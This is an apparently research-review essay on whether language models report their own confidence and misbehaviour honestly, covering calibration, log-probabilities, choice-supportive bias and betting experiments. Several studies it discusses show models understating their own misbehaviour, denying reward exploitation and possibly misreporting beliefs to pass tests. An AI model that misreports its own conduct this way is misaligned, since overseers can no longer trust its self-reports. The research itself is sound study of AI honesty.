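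The average difference is 0.15 across all six behaviours, but about 0.11 without this one. Showing the models the exact test questions reduced the difference to 0.05 for this behaviour and 0.09 overall.

Better behaviour could justify these differences only if the tested models behaved better, on average, than AI agents elsewhere. Even then the justification would be weak, because the models understated their own measured rates for five of the six kinds of misbehaviour, by between 0.08 and 0.42.

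A more serious problem is that replacing "you" with "capable AI agents in general" removes both the self and any reference to a particular model. When Blandfort and Pawar asked about tool misuse by specific, named models, the models flatly denied it for every one, including their competitors. At least for that behaviour, then, the denial isn't specifically self-serving. A question naming another model would be a more closely matched control.

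Some models also admit less when the question sounds more incriminating. When the description was vague, they gave moderate estimates of how often they would exploit a scoring rule. Once the prompt explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, a Gemini model's average prediction fell from 0.75 to zero and a DeepSeek model's from 0.44 to 0.08. Knowing more about the test should have made the models' predictions more accurate, but it led them to deny the behavior more strongly.

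The researchers added the comparison between self and others after seeing the test results and describe it as exploratory. They had predicted in advance that models would not overstate their own rates on average, and that prediction held for all eight evaluations it covered.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports the same tendency in how models judge individual actions, which they rate as less risky if they think they have just taken them.

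### What a stated number is

All of this evidence relies on the numbers that models state. A model generates a probability such as "90%" in the same way as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the number matches a quantity inside the model.

Models often state far more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. The models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The worst, Gemma 3 4B, was right about one time in six but stated roughly 94% confidence. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not eliminate the overconfidence.

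These models have at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger models may do better. The audit found no such consistent failure on four easier tests. The models were most misleading when they had little information about the answer.

A model might be equally overconfident about an answer from anyone else, so this kind of overconfidence is not self-serving in itself. But it does make a self-serving asymmetry harder to measure. If a model claims to be 95% sure, good news can raise its stated confidence by at most five points.

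Rounding makes this worse. Suppose a model gives good and bad news the same weight, moving its log-odds by 0.6 each time, but writes every probability to the nearest 5%. From 95%, good news raises its probability to 97.2%, which the model still writes as 95%. Bad news lowers the probability to 91.2%, which the model writes as 90%, so it seems to respond only to bad news.

If the same model starts at 90%, good news raises its confidence to 94.3%, which it rounds to 95%, and bad news lowers it to 83.2%, which it rounds to 85%. Its stated log-odds rise by 0.75 but fall by only 0.46, so it seems to favour itself. A matched control cancels this rounding error if the model starts from the same number in both conditions. But if seeing that an answer is its own makes the model start out more confident, as happened with Gemma in the latitude study, rounding alone can leave an asymmetry.

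Stating probabilities in words instead of numbers also introduces errors. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to translate eleven expressions into probabilities. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but generally gave them higher values. On average, models put "possible" at 51% and people put it at 37%. A researcher who used human norms to convert a model's "possible" into a number would therefore get a lower figure than the model would have given.

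Petridis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models read the same expression of uncertainty as a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they already believed. An adviser who calls the model's answer "likely right" might therefore influence the model more than one who calls it "likely wrong". That could look like a self-serving asymmetry, even though the model would do the same for any claim it believed. Researchers can avoid this by giving the adviser's accuracy as a percentage.

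Missing answers can also distort the results. With one wording of the question, Mistral 7B almost never gave a readable confidence figure on three of the five tests in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit. If a model in an own-company test became more evasive when the prompt named its maker, the remaining answers would not be a fair sample. Researchers should report how many answers they discarded in each condition.

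### Why the number does not reveal its source

*OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on scenarios in which they had no stake. Fourteen were biased towards good outcomes, and two Claude models were biased towards bad ones. The bias appeared only when the models had to work out a probability for themselves. When a scenario gave the probability outright, every model repeated it exactly.

This rules out a simple form of biased reporting, in which a model skews every number it writes. It does not show that the models' beliefs are optimistic or pessimistic, because a model could form an unbiased estimate and then skew it before stating it, while copying other numbers unchanged.

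Blandfort and Pawar gave models a way to admit to bad behaviour indirectly. In one version, a model could report how many statements on a list were true without saying which ones. If the models had known their real rates of bad behaviour and concealed them, this method should have revealed those rates. It did not do so on the evaluations where direct questions had failed. The models may have had no accurate estimate to conceal, or their habit of denial may have been strong enough to persist under indirect questioning. The researchers concluded that their experiments could not fully distinguish ignorance from misreporting.

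Claude's forecasts also don't show whether the model believes what it states. When the prompt mentions Anthropic, Opus 4.7 might expect the AI bubble to last longer, or it might expect the same outcome and state a more favorable number. Testing more wordings and comparing against a neutral model would give a better estimate of the gap, but would not show which explanation is true.

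## Do token log-probabilities show the same asymmetry?

Token log-probabilities give researchers a second measure of a model's belief, before the model writes its answer. If only the model's written numbers are biased in its own favour, the log-probabilities should not show that bias.

Token log-probabilities do not show the same asymmetry in the main experiment on this question. When Gemma can see its own earlier answer, its token probabilities shift towards that answer. But the model also gives too much weight to advice against its answer, which is the opposite of a self-serving asymmetry.

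### From logits to a belief

For a question with two options, a and b, the researcher uses only the logits for those two letters. All other tokens drop out of the calculation, so the method works only if the model was almost certain to continue with one of the two letters. The softmax function turns the logits into a confidence:

confidence in b = exp(logit of b / T) / [exp(logit of a / T) + exp(logit of b / T)]

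T is the temperature, a constant that makes the confidence less extreme when T is above 1. For example, if the logits are 14 for b and 10 for a, the confidence in b is 0.98 with T = 1 and 0.77 with T = 3.3, the value that Kumaran and colleagues used for Gemma 3 12B.

The researchers fitted this temperature on 40,000 latitude questions that they kept out of the main experiment. Gemma got 75.6% of them right, with a calibration error of 0.09. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5. Changing the temperature can't improve the AUROC on two-option questions, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

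For two options, the formula becomes very simple in log-odds:

log-odds of b = (logit of b − logit of a) / T

A wrong temperature therefore stretches or shrinks every shift in log-odds by the same factor. Although this can make a correct update look like an overreaction, it can't make a model that weighs good and bad news equally look biased. This holds only if the same temperature is right before and after the model reads advice. Kumaran and colleagues fitted theirs to first answers, then used it after the model had read advice.

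Researchers can also use token probabilities to measure a model's belief by showing it a proposed answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability of "True". This measure, called P(True), can behave quite differently from the probability of an answer token. The softmax forces the probabilities of the options to add up to 100%, so a higher probability for one leaves less for the others. P(True) is measured separately for each option, so it can be high for all four options of a question.

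### What happens when Gemma sees its own answer

The latitude study is a change-of-mind experiment with two turns. The researchers recorded Gemma's confidence in both options when it first answered and again after it received the advice. Unlike a person, the model has no access to its first answer unless the researchers include it in the second prompt.

They hid or showed this answer, had the adviser agree, disagree or leave its own answer blank, and varied the adviser's stated accuracy across six levels. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

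Overall, Gemma switched less often when it could see its answer (13.1%) than when the answer was hidden (32.5%). It gave up a visible answer only when the advice opposed it. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, the averages imply that Gemma switched roughly 12% of the time, though it had no new reason to. The researchers drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities, so two draws can differ even if nothing has changed. Token probabilities don't have this noise because they show the whole distribution.

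The researchers then looked at Gemma's confidence in its first answer, whether or not Gemma kept it. Seeing the answer raised this confidence by 0.21. Opposing advice lowered it by 0.48, and supporting advice raised it by 0.09. They call the increase from seeing the answer a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

The boost is hard to defend as sensible inference. The letter shown to Gemma is a random draw from probabilities it can recompute from the same question, so the letter adds no information about where the city is.

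The next table compares the model's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal Bayesian who starts with the same confidence and receives the same advice. Positive numbers mean the model was too confident. GPT-4o got 93% of the original latitude questions right, so the researchers gave it a harder set.

| Advice | Own answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
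| Blank | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Blank | Visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agrees | Visible | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Disagrees | Visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

The last row is the most misleading on its own, because Gemma 3 27B makes two large errors that cancel out. Seeing its own answer makes it too confident, and the adviser's disagreement makes it give way too much, so it looks almost perfectly Bayesian. In GPT-4o, the second error is much larger than the first.

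### Does the model really overweight disagreement?

When its answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have after disagreement and 1.1 times as far after agreement. The corresponding ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for the larger Gemma and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

These ratios are calculated from changes in probability, though, and probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose a model is 80% confident and hears from an adviser who is right 80% of the time. Its confidence should rise to 0.94 after agreement and fall to 0.50 after disagreement. If it overreacts equally to both, moving its log-odds twice as far as it should, it ends at 0.985 or 0.20. The ratio of actual to correct change is then 2.0 for disagreement but only 1.3 for agreement, because the confidence had little room to rise. Some of the published gap must come from this.

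I doubt that all of it does. With the answer hidden, the researchers worked out how confident Gemma had to be before it would stand by its answer more often than not. Against an adviser who was right 50% of the time, and so provided no information, it needed a confidence of 0.77. Against advisers with accuracies of 60% and 70%, it needed 0.92 and 0.96, while an ideal reasoner would need only 0.60 and 0.70. This is a large overreaction to disagreement, and it doesn't depend on comparing rises with falls.

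There is also evidence in log-odds. The researchers fitted a regression to Gemma's confidence on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that they had converted to four options. Its weights act on the log-odds of the confidence:

| Own answer | Weight on supporting advice | Weight on opposing advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 1.66 | 3.13 |
| Visible | 0.46 | 2.82 |

They scaled the two kinds of advice differently, so comparisons down a column are fairer than comparisons across a row. The column comparisons count against the idea that Gemma protects its answer by discounting opposing advice. If it did, seeing its answer should have reduced the weight on opposing advice most. That weight barely fell, while the weight on supporting advice fell by almost three quarters.

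Even this second drop may not mean much, because Gemma's confidence on the latitude questions was mostly above 0.9 when it could see its answer and the adviser agreed. That left little room for it to rise, the same problem that *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes for forecasts stated at 100%. This problem affects token probabilities less than written numbers. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B for its confidence on MMLU-Pro, over 98% of the replies were exactly 100, but its token probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones.

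In the same regression, showing Gemma its own answer added about 1.4 to its log-odds. Agreement from an adviser who is right 80% of the time should add the same amount on a two-option question.

The regression therefore supports the earlier reading that Gemma's self-serving error is a constant boost to its confidence. Such a boost makes a model overconfident as soon as it sees its answer, even if no evidence ever arrives, whereas a model that discounts bad news becomes overconfident only as evidence against its answer accumulates.

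### Copying, or loyalty?

Gemma may just be copying the letter it sees. To test this, the researchers gave it a task it always gets right, choosing which of two numbers is even, and showed it the wrong answer as if it were its own. Gemma changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was right, so it clearly still reads the question. But it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, which it would never have given itself, so I don't think the experiment rules out copying as part of the explanation. Some of those cases may be due to the adviser.

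Another possibility is that the model gives more weight to text in the prompt than to facts it has to recall. To test this, the researchers made up cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so that the facts were in the text as well as the answer. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. The effect therefore persists, but its size relative to the main experiment is unclear, because the researchers report no significant difference in the text but call the effect significantly lower in a figure caption.

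The best control credited the visible answer to another model, and this removed the effect on switching. The researchers reported only switching rates for this control, so we don't know whether the boost in log-probabilities disappears too.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) fills part of this gap by presenting each of a question's four options as either the model's answer or the user's, and measuring the model's confidence in it with P(True), a written percentage or a verbal expression. The four confidences should add up to 100%. Averaged across models, they totalled 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options were presented as the model's answers, and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

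Only one of the four options can be right, so totals like these include a lot of confidence in wrong answers. The result is also evidence against sycophancy as the explanation, because sycophancy should raise confidence in what the user says. It supports the view that authorship alone raises confidence, in token probabilities as well as in written numbers. However, the comparison was with a user rather than another model, and a model might reasonably expect users to propose wrong answers more often. The comparison also included no evidence to update on, so it tests the boost in confidence but not how models weigh good and bad news.

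### How far the finding extends

The boost also appears in larger models. Confidence rose by 0.20 in Gemma 3 27B and by 0.14 in GPT-4o. But its effect on behaviour varied a lot. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 27B changed its answer in 73.8% of cases when that answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. GPT-4o switched in 87.9% and 83.8%, so seeing its answer made little difference. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, was much more like Gemma, with 81.8% and 36.2%. A small DeepSeek model couldn't follow the advice at all, since it switched more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed.

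These figures come from the July 2025 preprint. A version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, but there seems to be no independent replication of the two-turn design. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested 19 models for choice-supportive bias, but they used tasks adapted from studies of human memory and evaluation rather than repeating this experiment. All the models in the preprint are now old, and the method is less suited to newer models that reason at length. These models resolve most of their uncertainty before the answer token, so the token's probability carries little information. Kumaran found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than log-probabilities did in four of seven tests on reasoning models.

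### Updating forecasts, measured both ways

Stated and token probabilities may differ even when the model has no stake in the question, so a difference on self-related questions is hard to interpret without checking this. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, measured both kinds of probability. They matched questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus with news articles, giving 1,613 pairs. Six small models made a forecast before and after reading the news, and the researchers compared each change with the change in the human crowd's forecast.

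Neither stated confidence nor token probabilities were clearly better at tracking the crowd. In the best model, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, stated confidence moved in the same direction as the crowd in 35.3% of cases and token probabilities did in 34.4%. The gap was also less than one percentage point in the other five models. These results are close to random guessing, since there were three possible directions (up, down and no change). By both measures, the models also moved much too little.

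I wouldn't rely on this as evidence that stated and token probabilities update alike when nothing is at stake. If they did, a gap on self-related questions would be meaningful. The token measure was the average probability of all the tokens in the model's answer, not the probability of "Yes". If bad news made a model surer of "No", it would write "No" with a higher probability, so the measure would rise when the forecast should fall. The researchers also ignored changes below five points for the token measure but counted every change in stated confidence, so the two measures had to match different targets.

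Another of their results suggests that a large part of the problem was the measurement, which subtracted one noisy probability from another and so hid some of what the model could work out. When they instead asked the models directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to 49%.

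The models in this study updated too little on news, while Gemma updated far too much when an adviser contradicted it. How much language models update varies, which is another reason to run the control on the same task as the self-related test.

### Is a token probability just another report?

So far I have treated the token probability as evidence of the belief behind the answer. The main objection is that it measures how likely the model is to say something, so it can share any bias that training has given to the stated numbers. The log-probability would then be another report from the model rather than a measure of its belief.

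Companies train chatbots to make the answers people prefer more probable, which directly changes the token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that such training may have made the models too deferential to opposing advice. Text already in the prompt also affects these probabilities. In Kim and Kang's experiments, the same answer received very different probabilities after different instructions.

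Good calibration doesn't answer the objection. If a model is usually right, its probabilities could match its accuracy after rescaling even if they reflect only a habit of favouring certain answers.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tried to go beyond calibration. They showed models simple images and asked, for example, which of two patches had the higher contrast. They controlled the strength of the evidence, varied irrelevant details such as the exact layout, and checked whether the difference between the two answer logits behaved like an internal measure of the evidence.

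The most demanding check is whether, as the images get easier, the logit difference grows for right answers and shrinks for wrong ones. This should happen if the answer depends on a noisy measure of the evidence, because a model would then rarely get an easy image wrong, and when it did, the noise would usually have pushed the measure only just past the point where the answer changes. A general preference for one answer would not be expected to produce this pattern. The researchers found it in four models on nearly every task they could test. It also appeared when Gemma 3 12B, the model in the change-of-mind experiment, judged which of two cities has more people, a task closely related to the latitude questions.

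On harder questions about cluttered scenes, the logit difference still predicted which answers were right, but the pattern for mistakes disappeared. The researchers don't count this as a failure, because nobody knows what the ideal pattern would be for such questions.

This leaves me fairly convinced that token probabilities contain a real estimate of the evidence when a model first answers a simple question. But the same probabilities can also include a preference for one word over another. When two circles were placed so that "above" and "below" should have been equally likely, Qwen 2.5 7B would have said "below" only about one time in eight.

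The experiments also don't test the disputed case, because none of them shows the model its own earlier answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues note that a model may mix irrelevant information into the quantity it uses to decide, and its own visible answer could easily be such information. If so, the model's belief would have changed, and the logits would reflect it accurately. But the visible answer might instead make an answer letter more likely without changing the belief. Their results are consistent with both explanations.

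Comparing token probabilities with stated confidence doesn't settle the question either, because the two may not be independent. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers whether the stated number comes from the token probabilities or from a separate evaluation of the answer. If it comes from the token probabilities, finding the same slant in both would add no evidence. Kumaran's results suggest that the two are at least partly separate, because in models that don't reason first, token probabilities predicted whether an answer was right better than stated confidence did.

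Several experiments could answer the objection, and most would need few resources. The first is to repeat the control that credits the answer to another model, and publish the log-probabilities this time. The prompt should include the same accuracy figure for both sources. If the boost is equally large for another model's answer, it doesn't depend on whose answer the model is judging.

A second test would swap the letters between turns, so that 25.3 degrees is option b in the first prompt and option a in the second. A boost from repeating a letter should stay with that letter, while one from a change of belief should follow the latitude to its new letter. Asking the model which option is wrong would be a similar test, because it would have to name the other letter to stand by its answer.

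Researchers could also ask about something that follows from the answer, without repeating either of the original options. A model that has become more confident that Ban Pa Sak lies at 25.3 degrees should also become more confident that it lies north of a city at 20 degrees, and by more than if another model had given the answer. Bangkok, at about 13.8 degrees, would be a worse comparison because both options are north of it. If the extra confidence also appears in answers to the new question, it would be much harder to dismiss as a habit of repeating an answer.

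Finally, the same test could compare a model before and after its training on human preferences. If the boost appears only afterwards, training produced it, but it could have changed the model's beliefs or only what it tends to say. Telling which would still require the question about the third city.

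## Do models bet as if they believed what they say?

Token log-probabilities may be another way for a model to report a belief, with the same slant as the numbers it writes. Choices could reveal more about what the model believes, because they have consequences. A model can write that it is 52% sure of its answer regardless of what it believes. If it then turns down an even bet on that answer, something other than the stated 52% must be guiding its choice.

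### Paying people to be accurate

Economists and political scientists have the same problem with people, since someone who claims to be cleverer than average may believe it or may just enjoy saying it. Experimenters therefore try to penalise exaggeration.

*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* describes a common method for eliciting beliefs. A student states the chance that she scored in the top half on a test, say 60%, and the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is below 60, she wins a prize if she did score in the top half. If it is above 60, she wins the prize with a percentage chance equal to the number drawn. If she thinks her chance is 60% but states 80%, a draw of 70 leaves her with what she believes is a 60% chance of the prize, when stating 60% would have given her a 70% chance. Understating can also make her less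 likely to win, so she does best by stating what she believes.

People have shown self-serving asymmetries even in experiments with incentives like these. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius and co-authors tracked what 656 undergraduates believed about their relative performance on an IQ test as they received noisy feedback. The students gave positive feedback substantially more weight than negative. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people feedback about their intelligence and beauty. People stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news, but after bad news they disregarded the strength of the signal, updated much less predictably and avoided further information. In a neutral control, it made no difference whether the news was good or bad.

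Later experiments have not always found this asymmetry. The students in Buser and colleagues' experiment gave both kinds of news almost equal weight on some tasks. In Gonzalez-Fernandez's experiment, individuals showed various biases, but most of these biases averaged out across the group.

Political scientists have used payment to study a different kind of slant, the partisan kind. In separate 2015 studies, Bullock and co-authors and Prior and co-authors paid people for correct answers to factual questions on which partisans tend to disagree, and the gaps between the parties' answers shrank.

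The students in the self-confidence experiments had a financial reason to be honest and still reacted more to good news, so boasting is an unlikely explanation. In the partisan experiments, however, payment changed the answers, so some of the original gap was probably expression and not belief. But payment can also make people think harder, in which case their paid answers don't quite reflect what they first believed. Any gap that remains after payment could also come from people who value supporting their party more than the money.

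### When a bet is worth taking

Suppose a bet wins r points if an answer is right and loses one point if it is wrong. For a model with confidence p in the answer, the expected gain is:

p × r − (1 − p)

The bet's expected value is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). At even odds (r = 1) the model should accept if its confidence is above 0.50, and at r = 2 it should accept above 0.33. More generally, if the model would win W points or lose L, the threshold is L/(W + L).

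In the earlier example, the model stated 0.517 after disagreement, and the question was whether it believed 0.517 or 0.432. Any bet with r between about 0.94 and 1.31 can distinguish the two, because a model that maximizes its expected points would accept the bet if it believed 0.517 and decline it if it believed 0.432. Outside that range, the model would make the same choice with either belief.

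### Do points in a prompt matter to a model?

The points a model wins by betting usually exist only in the prompt, so it can't use them as a student could spend ten dollars. It may still try to maximize them because the prompt tells it to, or because it is imitating how a person would bet. In either case, the payoffs work as an instruction rather than an incentive. Rewarding the model during training would be closer to a real incentive, but it would also change the model the researcher set out to measure.

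*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models bet a fictional currency, LLMCoin, on how other models would do on maths and logic questions. The researchers acknowledge that they did very little to convince the bettors that LLMCoin mattered, which may have weakened any effect of the incentive. In a handful of runs, models bet more LLMCoin than they had. The experiment had only nine runs per condition, too few to show much about how incentives work.

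*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can ignore payoffs. The researchers let models answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the penalty the researchers set. To maximise its expected score, a model should need only about 9% confidence to answer at the lowest penalty, but about 99% at the highest.

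The models hardly responded to the penalty. The table shows results for four of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. At those penalties, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The last two columns give the average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, for the model's own choices and then for the choices its stated confidence implied.

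| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that matched stated confidence | Score from own choices | Score from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.77 | 27% | −0.84 | −0.19 |

All ten models would have lost fewer points if they had used their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain. Telling them to do this made almost no difference.

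It seems much more likely that the models have a strong habit of answering and mostly ignored the penalty than that their choices reveal their real beliefs and their stated confidence is too low. To justify answering despite a 100-point penalty, a model would have to be over 99% sure, but the scores imply that all ten models got more than half of these questions wrong. Wang and colleagues do accept that a model's internal confidence might fit its choices better than its stated confidence does.

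In a test of self-serving bias, a model that ignores payoffs might accept every bet on its own answer, which would look like an inflated belief that the answer is right. Before interpreting a bet, a researcher should check that the model accepts fewer bets as the odds get worse.

Six of the ten models were small or fast versions of larger ones, and more capable models may do better. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models they tested came much closer to acting on a consistent threshold. Some older models struggled even to express their confidence as odds. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models for fair betting odds on their own answers to questions about causation. With a shortened version of the question, GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 in 81% of cases. The odds were significantly related to stated confidence only for GPT-4o, and they were not significantly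 related to accuracy for any of the models.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested bets on real events using 366 open questions from Metaculus. They measured seven models' beliefs in two ways, from a written probability and from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". They then gave each model a market price for the event and $100 of imaginary capital, and told it how to value its winnings.

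In such a market, the betting threshold is the price. At a price of 0.454, a bet on "Yes" risks 45.4 cents to win 54.6, so it is worth taking if the model's confidence in "Yes" is above 0.454. Below that, the model should bet on "No".

At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its measured belief implied, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Poor betting skill doesn't fully explain this, because six of the seven models (all but Gemma 2 9B) always picked the right side when the researchers offered bets on a fair coin at prices of 0.25 and 0.75. The bets on real events weren't random either, because the models mostly picked the same side when the researchers changed how they should value their winnings.

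This may not mean that the models disbelieve their forecasts, because the betting prompt also showed the market price, which is evidence about the event. However, a reasonable model would move its forecast towards the price, not past it, so seeing the price would make its bets smaller without changing their direction.

Other differences between the two measures could reverse a bet. The betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate first and allowed it to reason, whereas the token measure required an immediate "T" or "F". If the model's first forecast was close to the price, a small change during reasoning could move it to the other side of the price.

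Another problem is that the researchers' sample betting prompt illustrates the rule with a single case, in which the trader's estimate is ten points above the price and the trader bets on "Yes". The coin-toss prompt, used in the control, contains one example in each direction. A model that imitated the examples would therefore bet on "Yes" too often in the main experiment but not in the control. Repeating the experiment with balanced examples, and asking for the forecast again just before the bet, would show how much of the mismatch remains.

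Pal and colleagues also tested whether models stood by their own answers when challenged with remarks such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". A consistent model should stand by its answers more often when it is more confident in them. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if higher confidence always goes with standing by answers more often and −1 if it always goes with doing so less often. Across four sets of questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

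The result can depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Kumaran and colleagues also used, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers measured its confidence by token probabilities, so it was more willing to abandon the answers it seemed surest of. When they asked it each question 100 times and counted how often it repeated its answer, the score was 0.64. Only the measure of confidence changed, so a mismatch between confidence and choice can come from measuring confidence badly.

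### Two tests that need no assumption about payoffs

Yamin and colleagues assume nothing about how a model values the possible outcomes, so they avoid the problem of motivating it. Their framework requires only that the model tends to pick actions that are better according to its beliefs, with some randomness, and they derive two tests from this.

The first is the sufficiency test. Among patients for whom the model states the same probability, its decisions should not help predict who has the condition.

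The second test, monotonicity, checks whether a model's choices move in the right direction as its stated probability rises. This is simple to check when a model can only diagnose a condition or rule it out. But these models could also defer, and nobody knows how much a model values deferring. The researchers therefore divided the stated probabilities into five groups, from low to high, and looked for any set of values for the three actions under which the choices shifted steadily towards treating the patient as ill.

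In a made-up example, ruling out the condition counts as 0, deferring as 0.4 and diagnosing it as 1. In the lowest group, the model rules out the condition for 80% of patients and defers for 20%, an average of 0.08. In the next group, it rules out the condition for 50%, defers for 40% and diagnoses it in 10%, an average of 0.26. The average has moved in the right direction, rising by 0.18. The test statistic is the smallest such step between neighbouring groups, with the values chosen to make that step as large as possible. If it is negative, no set of values can explain the choices.

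The experiment covered four medical tasks. Two used real data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models that a paediatrics expert had built for fever and crying in children. The researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 patients per task, with five repetitions.

The sufficiency test failed for all 16 combinations of model and task. To see how much this mattered, the researchers measured how much better they could predict the true diagnosis from the model's action and stated probability than from the probability alone.

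| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from knowing the action | Tasks with strictly monotonic choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The researchers conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, which is true on average but not for every task. On the heart disease task, knowing the action reduced the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek. Knowing the action gave no clear improvement in half of the 16 combinations.

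Choices were strictly monotonic in nine combinations. In six more, the data were consistent with choices never moving in the wrong direction, but did not clearly show a shift at every step. Only Llama on the fever task violated monotonicity. So decisions generally moved with the stated probabilities, though the probabilities did not fully account for them.

The researchers caution that passing both tests would show only that a nearly rational agent who really held the stated beliefs could have made the same choices. A sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass by choosing actions that match its false reports.

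A self-serving model could pass without any such strategy. As noted earlier, inflating every probability about its own answers by the same rule would not make it fail the sufficiency test. The model would not fail the monotonicity test either, because the inflated numbers would stay in the same order.

Yamin and colleagues also tried giving the models something like an incentive for accuracy. In an alternative prompt, they told the models that their stated probabilities would be scored by squared error, a rule under which honest reporting gives the best expected score. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's stated probabilities no more than asking again would have, but it changed Llama's much more.

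The models had no personal stake in these diagnoses and may have had nothing to exaggerate, so the result doesn't show that scoring rules are useless. The same prompt would be more informative on the question about the AI bubble. If Claude's preference for Anthropic shrank under a scoring rule, as the partisan gaps did with payment, that would suggest Claude had been overstating what it believed. If the preference stayed the same, Claude might believe its forecast, or it might not care about the score.

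### When words and choices share a cause

A choice that matches a stated number doesn't always confirm that the model believes the number. In Kumaran's experiments, stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer rather than abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This held for four models that answer immediately and four that reason first. By contrast, how well token log-probabilities predicted abstention depended closely on how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

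The link between stated confidence and commitment also seems causal. When Kumaran changed Gemma 4's activations along a direction specific to stated confidence, the model's later decisions to abstain changed too.

This can be reconciled with Wang and colleagues' finding that models don't use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer. A model can withhold the answers it is least sure of without adjusting for the penalty. Its stated confidence would then predict which answers it withholds, even though it would withhold too many or too few for the payoffs.

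Kumaran's results strengthen the earlier concern that a model's outputs can share a bias. Seeing its own answer might make a model state more confidence and bet more readily without changing its belief about how likely the answer is to be right.

In other self-related tests, models' choices differ from what they say about themselves. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, asked 24 models to rate their own altruism and then to choose between selfish and generous options. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the average self-rating was 77.5%, but the models chose the generous option only 65.6% of the time. Mistral Nemo had one of the largest gaps. It rated itself at 79% but chose the generous option 48% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly underrated itself, at 81%, and chose the generous option 85% of the time.

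The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence that behaviour contradicts a self-serving report. The first is an average agreement of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, which Andric converted to a percentage, and there is no reason to expect it to equal the share of generous choices in 17 particular scenarios. The scenarios also asked the model to advise a friend, and a model could consider itself generous and still advise a friend not to give away their whole $100. It would be more convincing to ask each model how often it would pick the generous option in these scenarios, and how often another model would.

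### Learning from one's own choices

Choices can also show how a model learns from good and bad results. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert and co-authors had Claude 1.3, a model from 2023, play slot machines in imaginary casinos. Each casino had two machines, which had different chances of winning and paid either 50 cents or nothing. The prompt listed the results so far, and the model chose the next machine.

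The researchers inferred the model's beliefs from its choices with a standard equation from psychology:

new value = old value + α × (payout − old value)

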